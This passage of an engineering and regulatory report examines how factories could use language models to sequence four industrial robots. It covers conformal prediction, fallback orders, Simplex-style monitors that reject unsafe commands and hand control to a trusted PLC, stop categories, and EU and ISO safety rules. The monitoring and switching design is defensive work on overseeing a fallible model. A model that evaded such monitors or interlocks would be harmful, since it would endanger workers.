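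The 95% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a bad model produces a low threshold and long shortlists, and therefore more questions. But the guarantee assumes that new decisions come from the same conditions as the 400 examples, that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot carries out the chosen action successfully and that the person answers correctly.

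Decisions on a running line also depend on earlier ones, which breaks the basic method's assumption that they are independent. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by treating a whole task as one example and using the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in it. The 95% figure then applies to complete tasks.

In a test of the method, a real robot arm sorted toy food while PaLM-2L, a large Google model, chose the actions. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in a factory with clear recipes should need to ask less often.

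Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, applied the method to a small model, Gemma3-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. The main test was a simulated grid in which an agent had six possible actions, such as turning or picking up an object. The target was 95% of missions:

| Version of the model | Steps at which it asked | Missions with no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
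| After ordinary fine-tuning | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| After fine-tuning that also discouraged long shortlists | 9.7% | 49.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was so often confident and wrong that every shortlist had to include every action. Fine-tuning made the method usable, but a question rate of 9.7% would mean about 186 questions an hour on the four-robot line. Lowering the target to 85% reduced the rate to 1.0%, or about 19 questions an hour, but weakened the guarantee.

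The fine-tuned model still met the 95% target in a different grid with new objects, although the guarantee no longer applied. This result is encouraging for product changes, but it comes from a single test with 80 missions.

A 95% target is also low for a factory. At 120 parts an hour, it would allow wrong decisions on six parts every hour. Reducing this to one part in 1,000 would require at least 999 complete example parts, because with fewer the formula puts every command on the shortlist. Conformal prediction is therefore more useful for deciding when to consult someone about an exception than for protecting routine production.

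### The order of fallbacks

Once a check or sensor has found a problem, the software needs a fixed order of responses. It should start with the one that disturbs production least:

| Fallback | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model again | The reply was unreadable or rejected, and the robot can wait | It may fail again, and the time is lost |
| Use a fixed default sequence | The work is routine and the line state is reliable | It has no answer to unplanned events |
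| Pass the case to a larger model or a person | The event is an exception | It is slow, and the answer may still be wrong |
| Hold the robot where it is | Nobody has resolved the problem, and the position is harmless | Neighbouring robots soon have to wait |
| Stop the line | The equipment or the line state is unreliable | Someone has to restart it properly |

A second request should leave out the rejected command, as explained earlier. One retry is probably enough for a routine decision. More retries don't guarantee a working plan. In tests by Lim and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes failed to repair its plan in five attempts.

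The default sequence is the program the line would have used without a language model. It can take over most routine decisions immediately, without anyone being called. It can't handle a jammed press, so that case goes to a larger model or a person. The same checks should apply to commands from either one, because a tired operator can also send robot 2 into an occupied zone.

For some failures, the system should skip the earlier steps. If a housing is missing from the count, querying the model again would only produce another decision based on the same false record. If someone opens a guard, the safety function stops the robots without input from the task controller.

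### Simplex and its switching condition

The Simplex architecture is a well-established way to use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, by pairing it with a simple, trusted controller and a monitor that switches between them. Lui Sha, the computer scientist who developed it, explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). In the example, a fast sorting program might contain errors, while a slow one is proven correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any. If it finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is sorted, the system uses its result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore always correct, even if the fast program fails.

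A robot command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to know in advance whether it is the best choice. Simplex therefore asks something easier: if the robot carries out this command, can the simple controller still take over safely afterwards? Let R be the set of line states from which the simple controller can finish the work without breaking a rule. The monitor accepts command *a* in state *x* only if

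next(*x*, *a*) is in R,

where next(*x*, *a*) is every state that the command might lead to. If even one of them lies outside R, the monitor rejects the command. A command that is merely inefficient gets what Sha calls "the benefit of doubt".

On the four-robot line, the simple controller would be the PLC's fixed sequence. If the model makes robot 2 wait unnecessarily, the monitor allows it because the PLC can still finish every housing. The monitor would block the command that leads to the shared-zone deadlock described earlier, because the fixed sequence couldn't recover once robot 2 had entered the zone.

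Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller can handle, even when the normal controller is flying.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish shielding, which rejects or changes a single action, from switching, which hands control to the simple controller. A single bad command calls only for shielding, and the model can stay in control. A run of rejections, or a mismatch between the line state and the sensors, is a reason to switch. After a switch, it seems sensible to leave the PLC in charge until an engineer has found the cause, or at least until several parts have gone through normally. Otherwise control could pass back and forth between the model and the PLC every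 few seconds.

Sha requires that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one. On a robot line, the fixed sequence therefore needs its own sensor readings, because false reports from the model could make it act wrongly, just as they could with an interlock. The sequence also has to start on time. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers must design a new switching rule for each system.

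### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them as follows:

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts power to the drives immediately | Off |
| 1 | The robot comes to a controlled stop, and the system then cuts the power | Off |
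| 2 | The robot comes to a controlled stop | On |

A category 0 stop acts at once but gives up control of the arm. According to *Glossaries*, an appendix to a robot manual, each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. In the shared zone, a small deviation from that path could bring robot 2 into contact with robot 3.

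A category 2 stop suits an ordinary hold because the robot can continue as soon as a valid command arrives. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, warns that this type of stop is not for use when there is danger. The task controller should therefore be able to request a hold, but the independent safety system should determine when someone's safety requires cutting power.

### When stopping causes harm

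When the power is cut, a vertical axis usually relies on the brake in its motor to stay up. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that wear or oil can weaken this brake until the axis sinks or falls. A brake that passes a test while the axis is still may not stop a moving load as well as it did before. DGUV prefers a category 1 stop where the risk assessment allows it, because the motor slows the load before the power is cut, which reduces wear on the brake.

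The gripper may also let go. *Using the Robot Safely*, a chapter of a Yamaha robot manual, requires that grippers create no hazard, such as a loosened workpiece, when electricity or air pressure fails. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists released parts and failed grippers among the causes of robot injuries. If robot 1 is carrying a heavy housing when its model stops responding, it is usually better for the robot to put the housing down before holding position, provided nobody is nearby.

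Adhesive keeps curing while the robots stand still. If the bearing has to go in within ten minutes of applying the adhesive, a twelve-minute stop ruins any housing that was waiting for the press, even though no robot made a mistake. The line state needs to include when each housing received its adhesive, so that the press doesn't continue with a ruined housing after the restart.

A stopped robot can also block its neighbour. If robot 2 holds inside the shared zone, robot 3 can't enter and the line soon stops. If robot 3 is already moving on a path through the zone, the hold could contribute to a collision. Robot 2 can therefore hold immediately when it is outside the zone, but when it is inside, it should normally withdraw first along a fixed path. Engineers have to program and test that withdrawal in advance, because a model that has just failed can't be relied on to plan it.

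### Returning to a known state

After a stop, the line state contains what the software had recorded at the moment of the fault. Some operations may be half finished, and someone may have moved a part while clearing a jam. If the model resumed from that record, it could repeat or skip an operation.

The software should first cancel every pending command and discard any reply still on its way. It can then read the arm positions, grippers, fixtures and part tags, and mark as unknown every entry it can't confirm. A fixed program moves the robots back to their starting positions one at a time, beginning with any arm in the shared zone. People inspect or remove any housing whose history is unknown or whose adhesive has sat too long. For the four-robot line, this may mean scrapping two or three housings, which is cheaper than letting a doubtful one through.

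Nobody should be within reach when the robots start again. DGUV requires machine builders to prevent a vertical axis from starting unexpectedly while people have access to it. Robots differ in how they resume. Omron's safety manual for its Techman robots requires a reboot after a category 0 stop, but lets the factory choose between manual and automatic resumption after some protective stops. If anyone may have entered the robots' area, a person outside it should confirm that it is clear and then restart the line. The language model should have no command that restarts it. Running the first few parts with the fixed sequence would then show whether the record matches the line again before the model resumes control.

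### Giving a failed robot's work to another

When a broken robot prevents the line from returning to its old state, a language model might help by finding another robot to do the work. *Dynamic Task Adaptation for Multi-Robot Manufacturing Systems with Large Language Models* (Lim and Kovalenko, 2025) tested this with two real robot arms in neighbouring work cells. The tests used GPT-4o, which is far too large for local factory hardware.

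In each of 20 trials, the team simulated the failure of one arm. GPT-4o received the settings of the arms, cameras and storage areas, and proposed new settings for the remaining arm. That arm could reach only some of the failed arm's workplaces, and the prompt didn't list the tasks this made impossible. Separate software checked each proposal for reach and camera coverage. If a proposal failed the check, the software sent the model the reason, for example that a task needed camera B but the arm had only camera A, and the model generated another proposal.

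All 20 trials ended with a valid reassignment, 12 of them on the first attempt. In the other eight, the check stopped a faulty first proposal from reaching the robot, and a valid one took up to four retries. Typical errors included sending the arm somewhere it couldn't reach. The process took 19.4 seconds on average, with a range of 8.7 to 34.9 seconds, which is acceptable when a broken robot has already stopped production.

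The result supports asking the model again as a fallback, at least when the model is large and the error message is specific. It is weaker evidence that the task needs a language model. The checking software already contained the limits on reach and cameras, so an ordinary program could have searched for a valid assignment. Lim and Kovalenko argue that engineers can't define every constraint in advance. They are right, but the check can also only test for constraints that engineers have defined.

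On the invented line, reassignment would often be physically impossible. If robot 4 fails, robot 3 can take over driving the screws only if it can reach them and swap its press tool for a screwdriver. Otherwise the line has to wait for a repair.

### Fifty-eight fallbacks an hour

If the pre-execution check rejects 3% of the four-robot line's commands, the line will fall back about 58 times an hour, or once every 62 seconds. If each fallback went to a person and held up the line for a minute, an hour's worth of production would take almost two hours, so output would fall from 120 parts an hour to about 61. The person would also have about a minute to understand each case before the next arrived, which nobody can do carefully for a whole shift.

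The earlier fallbacks have to handle most of these cases. As a hypothetical example, if a second request to the model resolved half of them and the fixed sequence handled 25 of the remaining 29, a person would receive four an hour, leaving about 15 minutes for each. But if the model's errors are all in routine work that the fixed sequence does correctly, the factory should ask why it uses the model for those decisions.

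False alarms add to the load. Take a confidence monitor that catches 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly flags only 5% of correct ones, which is far better than any small model's stated confidence in Shen's tests. With 58 wrong decisions and 1,862 correct ones, it would raise

58 × 0.90 + 1,862 × 0.05 ≈ 52 + 93 = 145 alarms an hour.

Nearly two thirds of the alarms would be false. After a few hours of nuisance stops, which are stops without a real fault, an operator is likely to approve commands without reading them, and someone under pressure to meet the day's target may lengthen the watchdog's time limit or bypass a sensor that keeps tripping. Each change makes the line run better that day but removes protection against the rare real fault.

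Instructions not to bypass the checks will achieve little if most alarms are false. The factory should record how often each check stops the line needlessly and fix the worst one first, whether the cause is a dirty sensor, a badly worded event or a threshold that no longer suits the product. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design that reduces unnecessary fallbacks by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one. A robot line could do the same by listing the currently permitted commands in the model's prompt, so that the model proposes fewer commands the monitor has to refuse.

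Operators also need a legitimate way to keep producing when the model keeps causing problems. A switch could transfer the whole line to the fixed sequence while leaving the sensors and interlocks working.

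## What machine-safety standards and law require

A factory doesn't have to prove that a language model always chooses correctly, as long as something else prevents injury when it chooses wrongly. Safety standards and European law both distinguish between safety functions and ordinary control, although they word the distinction differently. A factory that uses the model for a safety function has to demonstrate a level of reliability that nobody has yet shown for a language model. If the model provides only ordinary control, which separate safety equipment can override, most of the requirements fall on that equipment.

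### Safety function or ordinary control

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, or Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk the measure is meant to reduce. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, new machines in the EU come under the Machinery Directive of 2006.

Under this definition, the function's purpose matters. Stopping the robots when a guard opens is meant to protect people, whereas choosing "drive screws" is meant to make a product, even though a wrong choice might hurt someone.

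A model can take on a safety function without being changed. Suppose camera software writes "person beside station 3" into the line state, and the model decides whether robot 3 may move. If no other equipment would stop the robot, the person's safety depends on the model's decision, so the model is performing a safety function even if the factory still calls it a task controller.

Engineers can test whether safety depends on the model by assuming that it could issue any command on its list, in any order and at the worst possible moment. If separate equipment would still prevent injury every time, the model provides ordinary control. The design has to change if only a sensible choice by the model would prevent an injury.

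### A risk assessment of the four-robot line

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to carry out a risk assessment. The manufacturer sets out how people will use the machine and might foreseeably misuse it, identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be, and removes or reduces the risks. A factory that builds a line for its own use counts as the manufacturer. When several machines work together as a whole, the assessment must cover their interactions, so assessing the four robots one at a time is not enough.

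For the invented line, part of the assessment might look like this:

| Wrong decision | Possible injury | What should prevent it | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 3 waits indefinitely | None | Nothing needed for safety | Ordinary control |
| Robot 3 presses a bearing into a dry seat | None at the line | An adhesive sensor and a PLC interlock, to protect the product | Ordinary control |
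| Robot 2 enters the occupied shared zone | Broken pieces hit someone nearby | A fence strong enough to contain them | Ordinary control |
| A jammed conveyor runs in reverse | A trapped hand | A guard switch that cuts power to the conveyor | Ordinary control |
| Robot 4 unloads a housing without screws | Part of it falls on someone | Depends on the layout | Depends on the layout |
| The model wrongly treats a person as clear of robot 3 | Crushing | Nothing except the model | Safety function |

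The dry joint could still hurt a customer if the product later came apart. Other laws on product safety cover that risk, so an error listed as harmless in this table may still be dangerous.

The unloading error shows how a wrong order of operations could injure someone. Suppose the screws hold a heavy end plate on the housing, and robot 4 hangs each finished part on an overhead conveyor that crosses a walkway. If the model commands the unloading before the screws are in, the plate could fall on someone a minute later. The fence and guard switches around the robots would not prevent this, because nobody has entered the robots' area and every arm has followed its programmed path.

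The regulation sets an order of priority for dealing with such a hazard. The manufacturer should remove it if possible, for example by moving the conveyor away from the walkway. Otherwise, the manufacturer should add protection, such as a net that can catch the plate. Warning people comes last. Both the new route and the net protect people on the walkway whatever order of operations the model chooses.

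If neither is practical, the line needs a device that prevents unloading until the screws are in. The regulation similarly requires devices to enforce the sequence of starting and stopping where safety depends on it. The device for the screws would perform a safety function, so the pre-execution check described earlier could do the job only if engineers built it to the same standard as other safety equipment. Ordinary software on the model's computer would not qualify, since one fault could disable both the model and the check.

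### Performance levels and dangerous failure rates

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e. To find the level a function needs, an engineer considers how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. A falling end plate could cause permanent injury, and a person underneath could hardly avoid it. If people cross the walkway only briefly and a few times per shift, the function needs level d.

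IEC 62061, another machine-safety standard, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Both scales correspond to ranges of the dangerous failure rate, the average frequency per hour of failures that leave the function unable to protect people:

| Dangerous failure rate per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | SIL 1 |
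| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | SIL 3 |

Level d therefore allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. If only one in 1,000 of the 58 errors an hour calculated earlier for 97% step accuracy consisted of unloading a housing without screws, the rate would be

58 ÷ 1,000 = 0.058 an hour,

or one every 17 hours. This is 58,000 times the upper limit for level d.

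A better error rate alone would not be enough. The rates in the table mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Mistakes in design or software are systematic failures, which means that the same cause produces them each time and only a change to the design or process removes them. The standards address these by requiring written specifications, reviews, tests and change control during development. A wrong command from a language model is closer to a systematic failure, because the same prompt can produce it again. But a reviewer can't find and correct a faulty line of code, as they could in a conventional program.

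### What the robot standard covers

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robot safety, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) describes as an incomplete machine. According to The Robot Report, Part 2 covers the application and the robot cell (the area where the robot works) and emphasizes risk assessment. A task controller for several robots therefore falls mainly under Part 2. The company that puts the line together has to consider what the model could make the robots do, because the maker of a single robot can't know which machines will be installed beside it.

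According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the changes to Part 1 include clearer requirements for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect robot safety, and sorts robots into two classes. The equipment maker IDEC explains that Class I robots have lower force and speed, while Class II includes most industrial robots and has stricter requirements. The class depends on the robot, so replacing its fixed sequence with a language model would not by itself change its class.

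### What functional-safety standards say about AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and IEC 62061 applies its approach to machines. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, which covers software, mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and a table marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Engineers can still use the technique if they justify it, and the entry does not concern models that choose robot operations. Under the standard, engineers are also expected to specify the software's behaviour and then check the program against that specification. This is a larger obstacle for language models, because they get most of their behaviour from training data.

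An international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, addresses this gap. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements of its own. It sorts AI by how the system uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the four-robot line |
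|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, with automated decisions | A model decides whether robot 3 may move near a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, without automated decisions | A model diagnoses a worn guard switch |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | A model drafts code for a safety PLC |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A task controller often triggers a safety interlock |
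| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it | A task controller has no influence on the safety equipment |

The report also sorts AI into three classes by how far engineers can verify it. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, engineers can close the gap with additional methods. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. Deep-learning models likely belong to Class II or III, and a language model with billions of parameters probably belongs to Class III.

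No recognised method reduces the risk of Class III technology sufficiently at levels A to C. At level D, engineers can apply the existing safety concepts to any class of AI, including AI that keeps learning during operation. It therefore matters a great deal whether a task controller belongs at level C or D.

The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A task controller could easily do this. Suppose people sometimes work beside the shared zone, so its interlock is a safety function. With a fixed sequence, the interlock might have to act once a month. If the model commanded robot 2 to enter the occupied zone once an hour, the interlock would have to act about 720 times as often.

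This could invalidate the original calculation for some safety designs. In a category 2 design under ISO 13849-1, the equipment should normally test itself at least 100 times as often as it has to act, unless it runs a fast enough test each time it acts. If it had to act once an hour, it would normally have to test itself at least every 36 seconds.

A pre-execution check can therefore improve safety even if it has no safety rating. It rejects most wrong commands before they reach the safety interlock, so the interlock acts rarely, as its designers assumed. Engineers should count the interlock's interventions and investigate if there are more than planned. Without limits on how often the interlock intervenes, it would be hard to justify placing the task controller at level D.

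A more binding document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. It will contain requirements, and its scope includes the use of conventional safety functions to protect people from a system that uses AI, according to the British standards body BSI. This is the arrangement proposed for the four-robot line. The specification was still unfinished in spring 2026. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April. DIN, the German standards body, still listed Part 1, on requirements, as a project in *Artificial intelligence*.

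### Legal duties that apply to ordinary control

The Machinery Regulation still applies to a model that performs no safety function, because it requires that errors in the logic of any part of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. The model is allowed to make mistakes if a guard or another protective measure keeps them from becoming dangerous. Foreseeable human error during operation must not create a hazard either, so the law already accounts for machines receiving some wrong commands.

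The regulation also requires protection against accidental and deliberate corruption. Connecting another device to the machine, such as the computer that runs the model on the invented line, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements, and the machine must collect evidence of changes to its software. If the model's computer could rewrite the program that controls the guard switches, an attacker who took over that computer could disable the switches.

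Before selling a machine or putting it into service, the manufacturer has to show that the machine meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone. From January 2027, an independent body has to take part if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and ensures a safety function. An independent body also has to take part if such a system is built into a machine, but it assesses only that system.

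For a one-off production line, the body could examine the individual system. A task controller that performs no safety function would not need this assessment, even if it used machine learning. A conventional safety PLC is in a different category, and its manufacturer can do the assessment alone if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

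The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, which includes systems that serve as safety components in products for which the law requires an independent assessment. Until this year, machinery was due to come under these requirements as well as the machinery rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, has largely ended the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation by leaving most requirements for AI in machinery to the latter. EUROGIP, a French organisation for the prevention of occupational risks, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can't know exactly what an AI-based safety function will require until they have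 the final text.

The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation no longer qualifies, a description that seems to fit a task controller well. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

The Machinery Regulation and the amended EU AI Act could classify the same controller differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must be designed or intended to perform a safety function and must be sold separately. Under the AI Act, a system qualifies if its failure would endanger people. A model that could cause an end plate to fall onto a walkway might therefore be a safety component under the AI Act only, and it would be high-risk only if the product also needed an independent assessment. A net under the conveyor would remove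 most of the uncertainty, because a wrong choice by the model would no longer endanger anyone.

### Does a model with fixed weights evolve?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards' *Distribution Warehouse With Automated Guided Vehicles And Robots Working On Conveyor Belt* (2025) argues that the term may cover more than many technologists assume. It is therefore unclear how the law would treat a small model that engineers fine-tune once and then install with fixed weights.

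The explanatory introduction to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) is the best guide to whether a small language model counts as self-evolving. It limits the rules on independent assessment of safety software to systems with self-evolving behaviour, and excludes software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out certain programmed functions. By this reading, a model with fixed weights is not self-evolving, even though machine learning produced it, because it can't learn from its work on the production line.

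There is also a case for a broader reading, because the same introduction lists dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for stricter treatment, and fixing the weights removes none of these. A language model is also very different from a program that engineers wrote to perform a few set functions. The narrower reading seems closer to the wording, but a factory that wanted to use a fixed model in a safety function should consult an independent assessment body before relying on it.

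A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. In the household-robot test described earlier, the software stored summaries of past attempts for the model to consult. A task controller with such a memory could make different decisions from week to week, which would make it harder to argue that its behaviour does not evolve. Building each prompt from a fresh snapshot avoids this problem, provided the snapshot contains no accumulated advice from the model.

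The classification has some effect even outside the safety functions. If a control system has self-evolving behaviour and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, the Machinery Regulation requires it to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct the machine at all times. Both requirements are sensible for any task controller, and an engineer can meet them without settling the legal question.

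### When a model update becomes a modification

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made after a machine enters service is a "substantial modification" only if it meets three conditions: the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it; it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk; and it requires either new guards or protective devices that affect the existing safety controls, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Both software updates and mechanical changes can meet these conditions.

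Anyone who makes a substantial modification in the course of their work takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. On the four-robot line, typical changes might have these consequences:

| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| New weights, with the same operations and safety equipment | No substantial modification if the equipment still covers every possible command |
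| A new prompt or recipe using existing operations | The same, after a check for new hazardous sequences |
| A new operation that swings parts beyond the fence | Probably a substantial modification if it was unplanned and needs new protective devices and safety logic |
| Permission for the model to override a guard switch | The model can now defeat a safety function, so the factory should reject the change |

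According to the introduction to the European Union regulation, the risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. The manufacturer could, for example, specify in advance that new weights are acceptable as long as the list of operations, the speed limits and the interlocks stay the same. Keeping the model outside the safety functions lets the factory replace it without repeating the whole safety assessment, because the original assessment never relied on the model to choose correctly.

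An update that counts as minor under the law can still change the model's decisions, so engineers should treat the weights, prompt, output grammar and software settings as one version, test them together and keep the previous version ready to restore.

### Matching requirements to methods

Most of the requirements lead to familiar engineering measures:

| Requirement | Method | On the four-robot line |
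|---|---|---|
| Errors in control logic must not create hazards | Separation | A safety PLC has its own sensors, and the model's computer can't change its program |
| Hazardous movement must not start while a guard is open | Interlock | A guard switch keeps the conveyor's drive off regardless of the model's command |
| A machine that stops with its power on must stay stopped | Monitored stop | Safety equipment cuts the power if a robot arm moves during the stop |
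| Foreseen updates belong in the risk assessment | Change control | Engineers compare each new model and operation with the assessed limits |
| Authorities must be able to check compliance | Records | The factory keeps software versions and the evidence for the safety design |

In the category 2 stop described earlier, the robot keeps its power, and the Machinery Regulation requires equipment to monitor and maintain such a stop. A reply of `wait` from the model does not protect someone entering the robots' area, because the next reply could start the arm again.

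A machine's log must show which versions of its safety software were uploaded after it entered service, and the log must cover five years from each upload. Self-evolving safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions and keep it for one year. The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. These rules do not clearly require a factory to save every prompt and reply from an ordinary task controller. The factory should probably save them anyway for a reasonable period, because an investigator would need them to find out why the model gave a dangerous command.

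A person who approves each command is a poor substitute for an interlock. The regulation requires designers to avoid work that involves monitoring with lengthy concentration, and approving every command is that kind of work. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards notes that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can introduce new risks. A person can usefully decide what to do about a jam, but the guard switch should work even if that decision is wrong.

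### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment for machinery. OSHA regulates employers and has no standard specifically for industrial robots. It applies general rules, such as those on machine guarding and disconnecting energy sources during maintenance, and the employer's duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

The US robot standard, ANSI R15.06, is the national adoption of ISO 10218. When ISO published the 2025 revision, RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that a matching US edition should follow later that year. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. An American factory therefore has good reason to use much the same separation and interlocks as a European one, though it doesn't have to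 decide whether its model is self-evolving under EU law.

### Whether the existing standards are enough

There is a good argument that a task controller outside the safety functions needs no new kind of standard. Safety engineers have never assumed that ordinary control is free of errors. PLC programs contain mistakes, sensors fail and operators press the wrong button. If the fence, guard switches and safety PLC protect people from all of these, they can also protect them from a language model. The guidance for usage level D supports this view, provided the controller really is separate from the safety functions.

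Conventional safety equipment may not cover hazards that arise from the choice of task. It usually monitors people, guards and robot movement, not whether a part has all its screws. In the walkway example, the injury comes from running operations in the wrong order, though each is safe when it follows the right one. A risk assessment based on a fixed sequence could easily miss this hazard because the fixed program would never unload a housing without screws.

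A flexible controller greatly increases the number of cases to consider. Five operations on one housing can be ordered in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the dependency graph for the invented line allows only one of them. The total is higher if the model can skip or repeat operations, or if the robots work on several housings at once. Workers may also rely on the usual order to judge where an arm will move next, so an unusual but permitted sequence could surprise them.

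Despite this objection, the standards do not exempt such hazards, because the risk assessment has to include foreseeable dangers and interactions between machines, whatever controls them. But a general duty to identify hazards gives engineers little help in finding one dangerous sequence among thousands. The existing standards seem adequate for designing a net, interlock or guard, but much less helpful for discovering that one is needed.

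Engineers could describe a forbidden situation, such as "unscrewed housing above the walkway", and use the software that checks every order a plan allows to search for any series of permitted commands that leads to it. They could repeat the search whenever they add an operation, but wouldn't need to when they change only the model, because a new model with the same commands can only choose sequences the search has already covered.

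## How much testing would show that the model is reliable enough

A search of every permitted order can reveal a dangerous sequence, but engineers have to test a particular model to find out how often it would choose that sequence. The number of tests they need grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls.

### The rule of three

Suppose each decision has the same unknown chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n decisions in a row all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing n successes, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p so high that such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is the value of p for which

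(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three: if n independent tests show no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

GPT-4o's perfect score on the 100 Stuttgart cases is therefore still consistent with an error rate of nearly 3%, or about 58 errors an hour on the four-robot line. For the best small model, which made three mistakes, the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of 7.6%. Both limits are too low because the training and test cases overlap.

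The next table shows how long the invented line would have to run without a failure, day and night, to support stricter claims:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free decisions needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.6 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1.8 years |

If the model fails one test, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the engineer needs over 50% more tests.

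### Three million hours without a failure

If the model performed a safety function at performance level d, it would have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. At 1,920 decisions an hour, the limit for a single decision is

10⁻⁶ ÷ 1,920 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 5 in 10 billion. By the rule of three, the line would have to run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 342 years. A company with 342 identical lines could finish in a year, if it were willing to let people rely on an unproven safety function in the meantime.

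Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software in general. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers aircraft software that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Testing whether it meets that limit would take over a million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli class failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as "moderate" reliability, so the limit for level d is not especially strict by their standards.

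Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a period of perfect operation implies about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 good hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of another 9,000.

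Fixing errors as they are found during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the common errors appear first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average.

### When only some errors are dangerous

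Most wrong decisions on the line waste time or parts without endangering anyone. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, the model could make one error of any kind every 1,000 hours and stay within the limit. Showing that its error rate is this low would take 3,000 hours without an error, or about four months of continuous operation.

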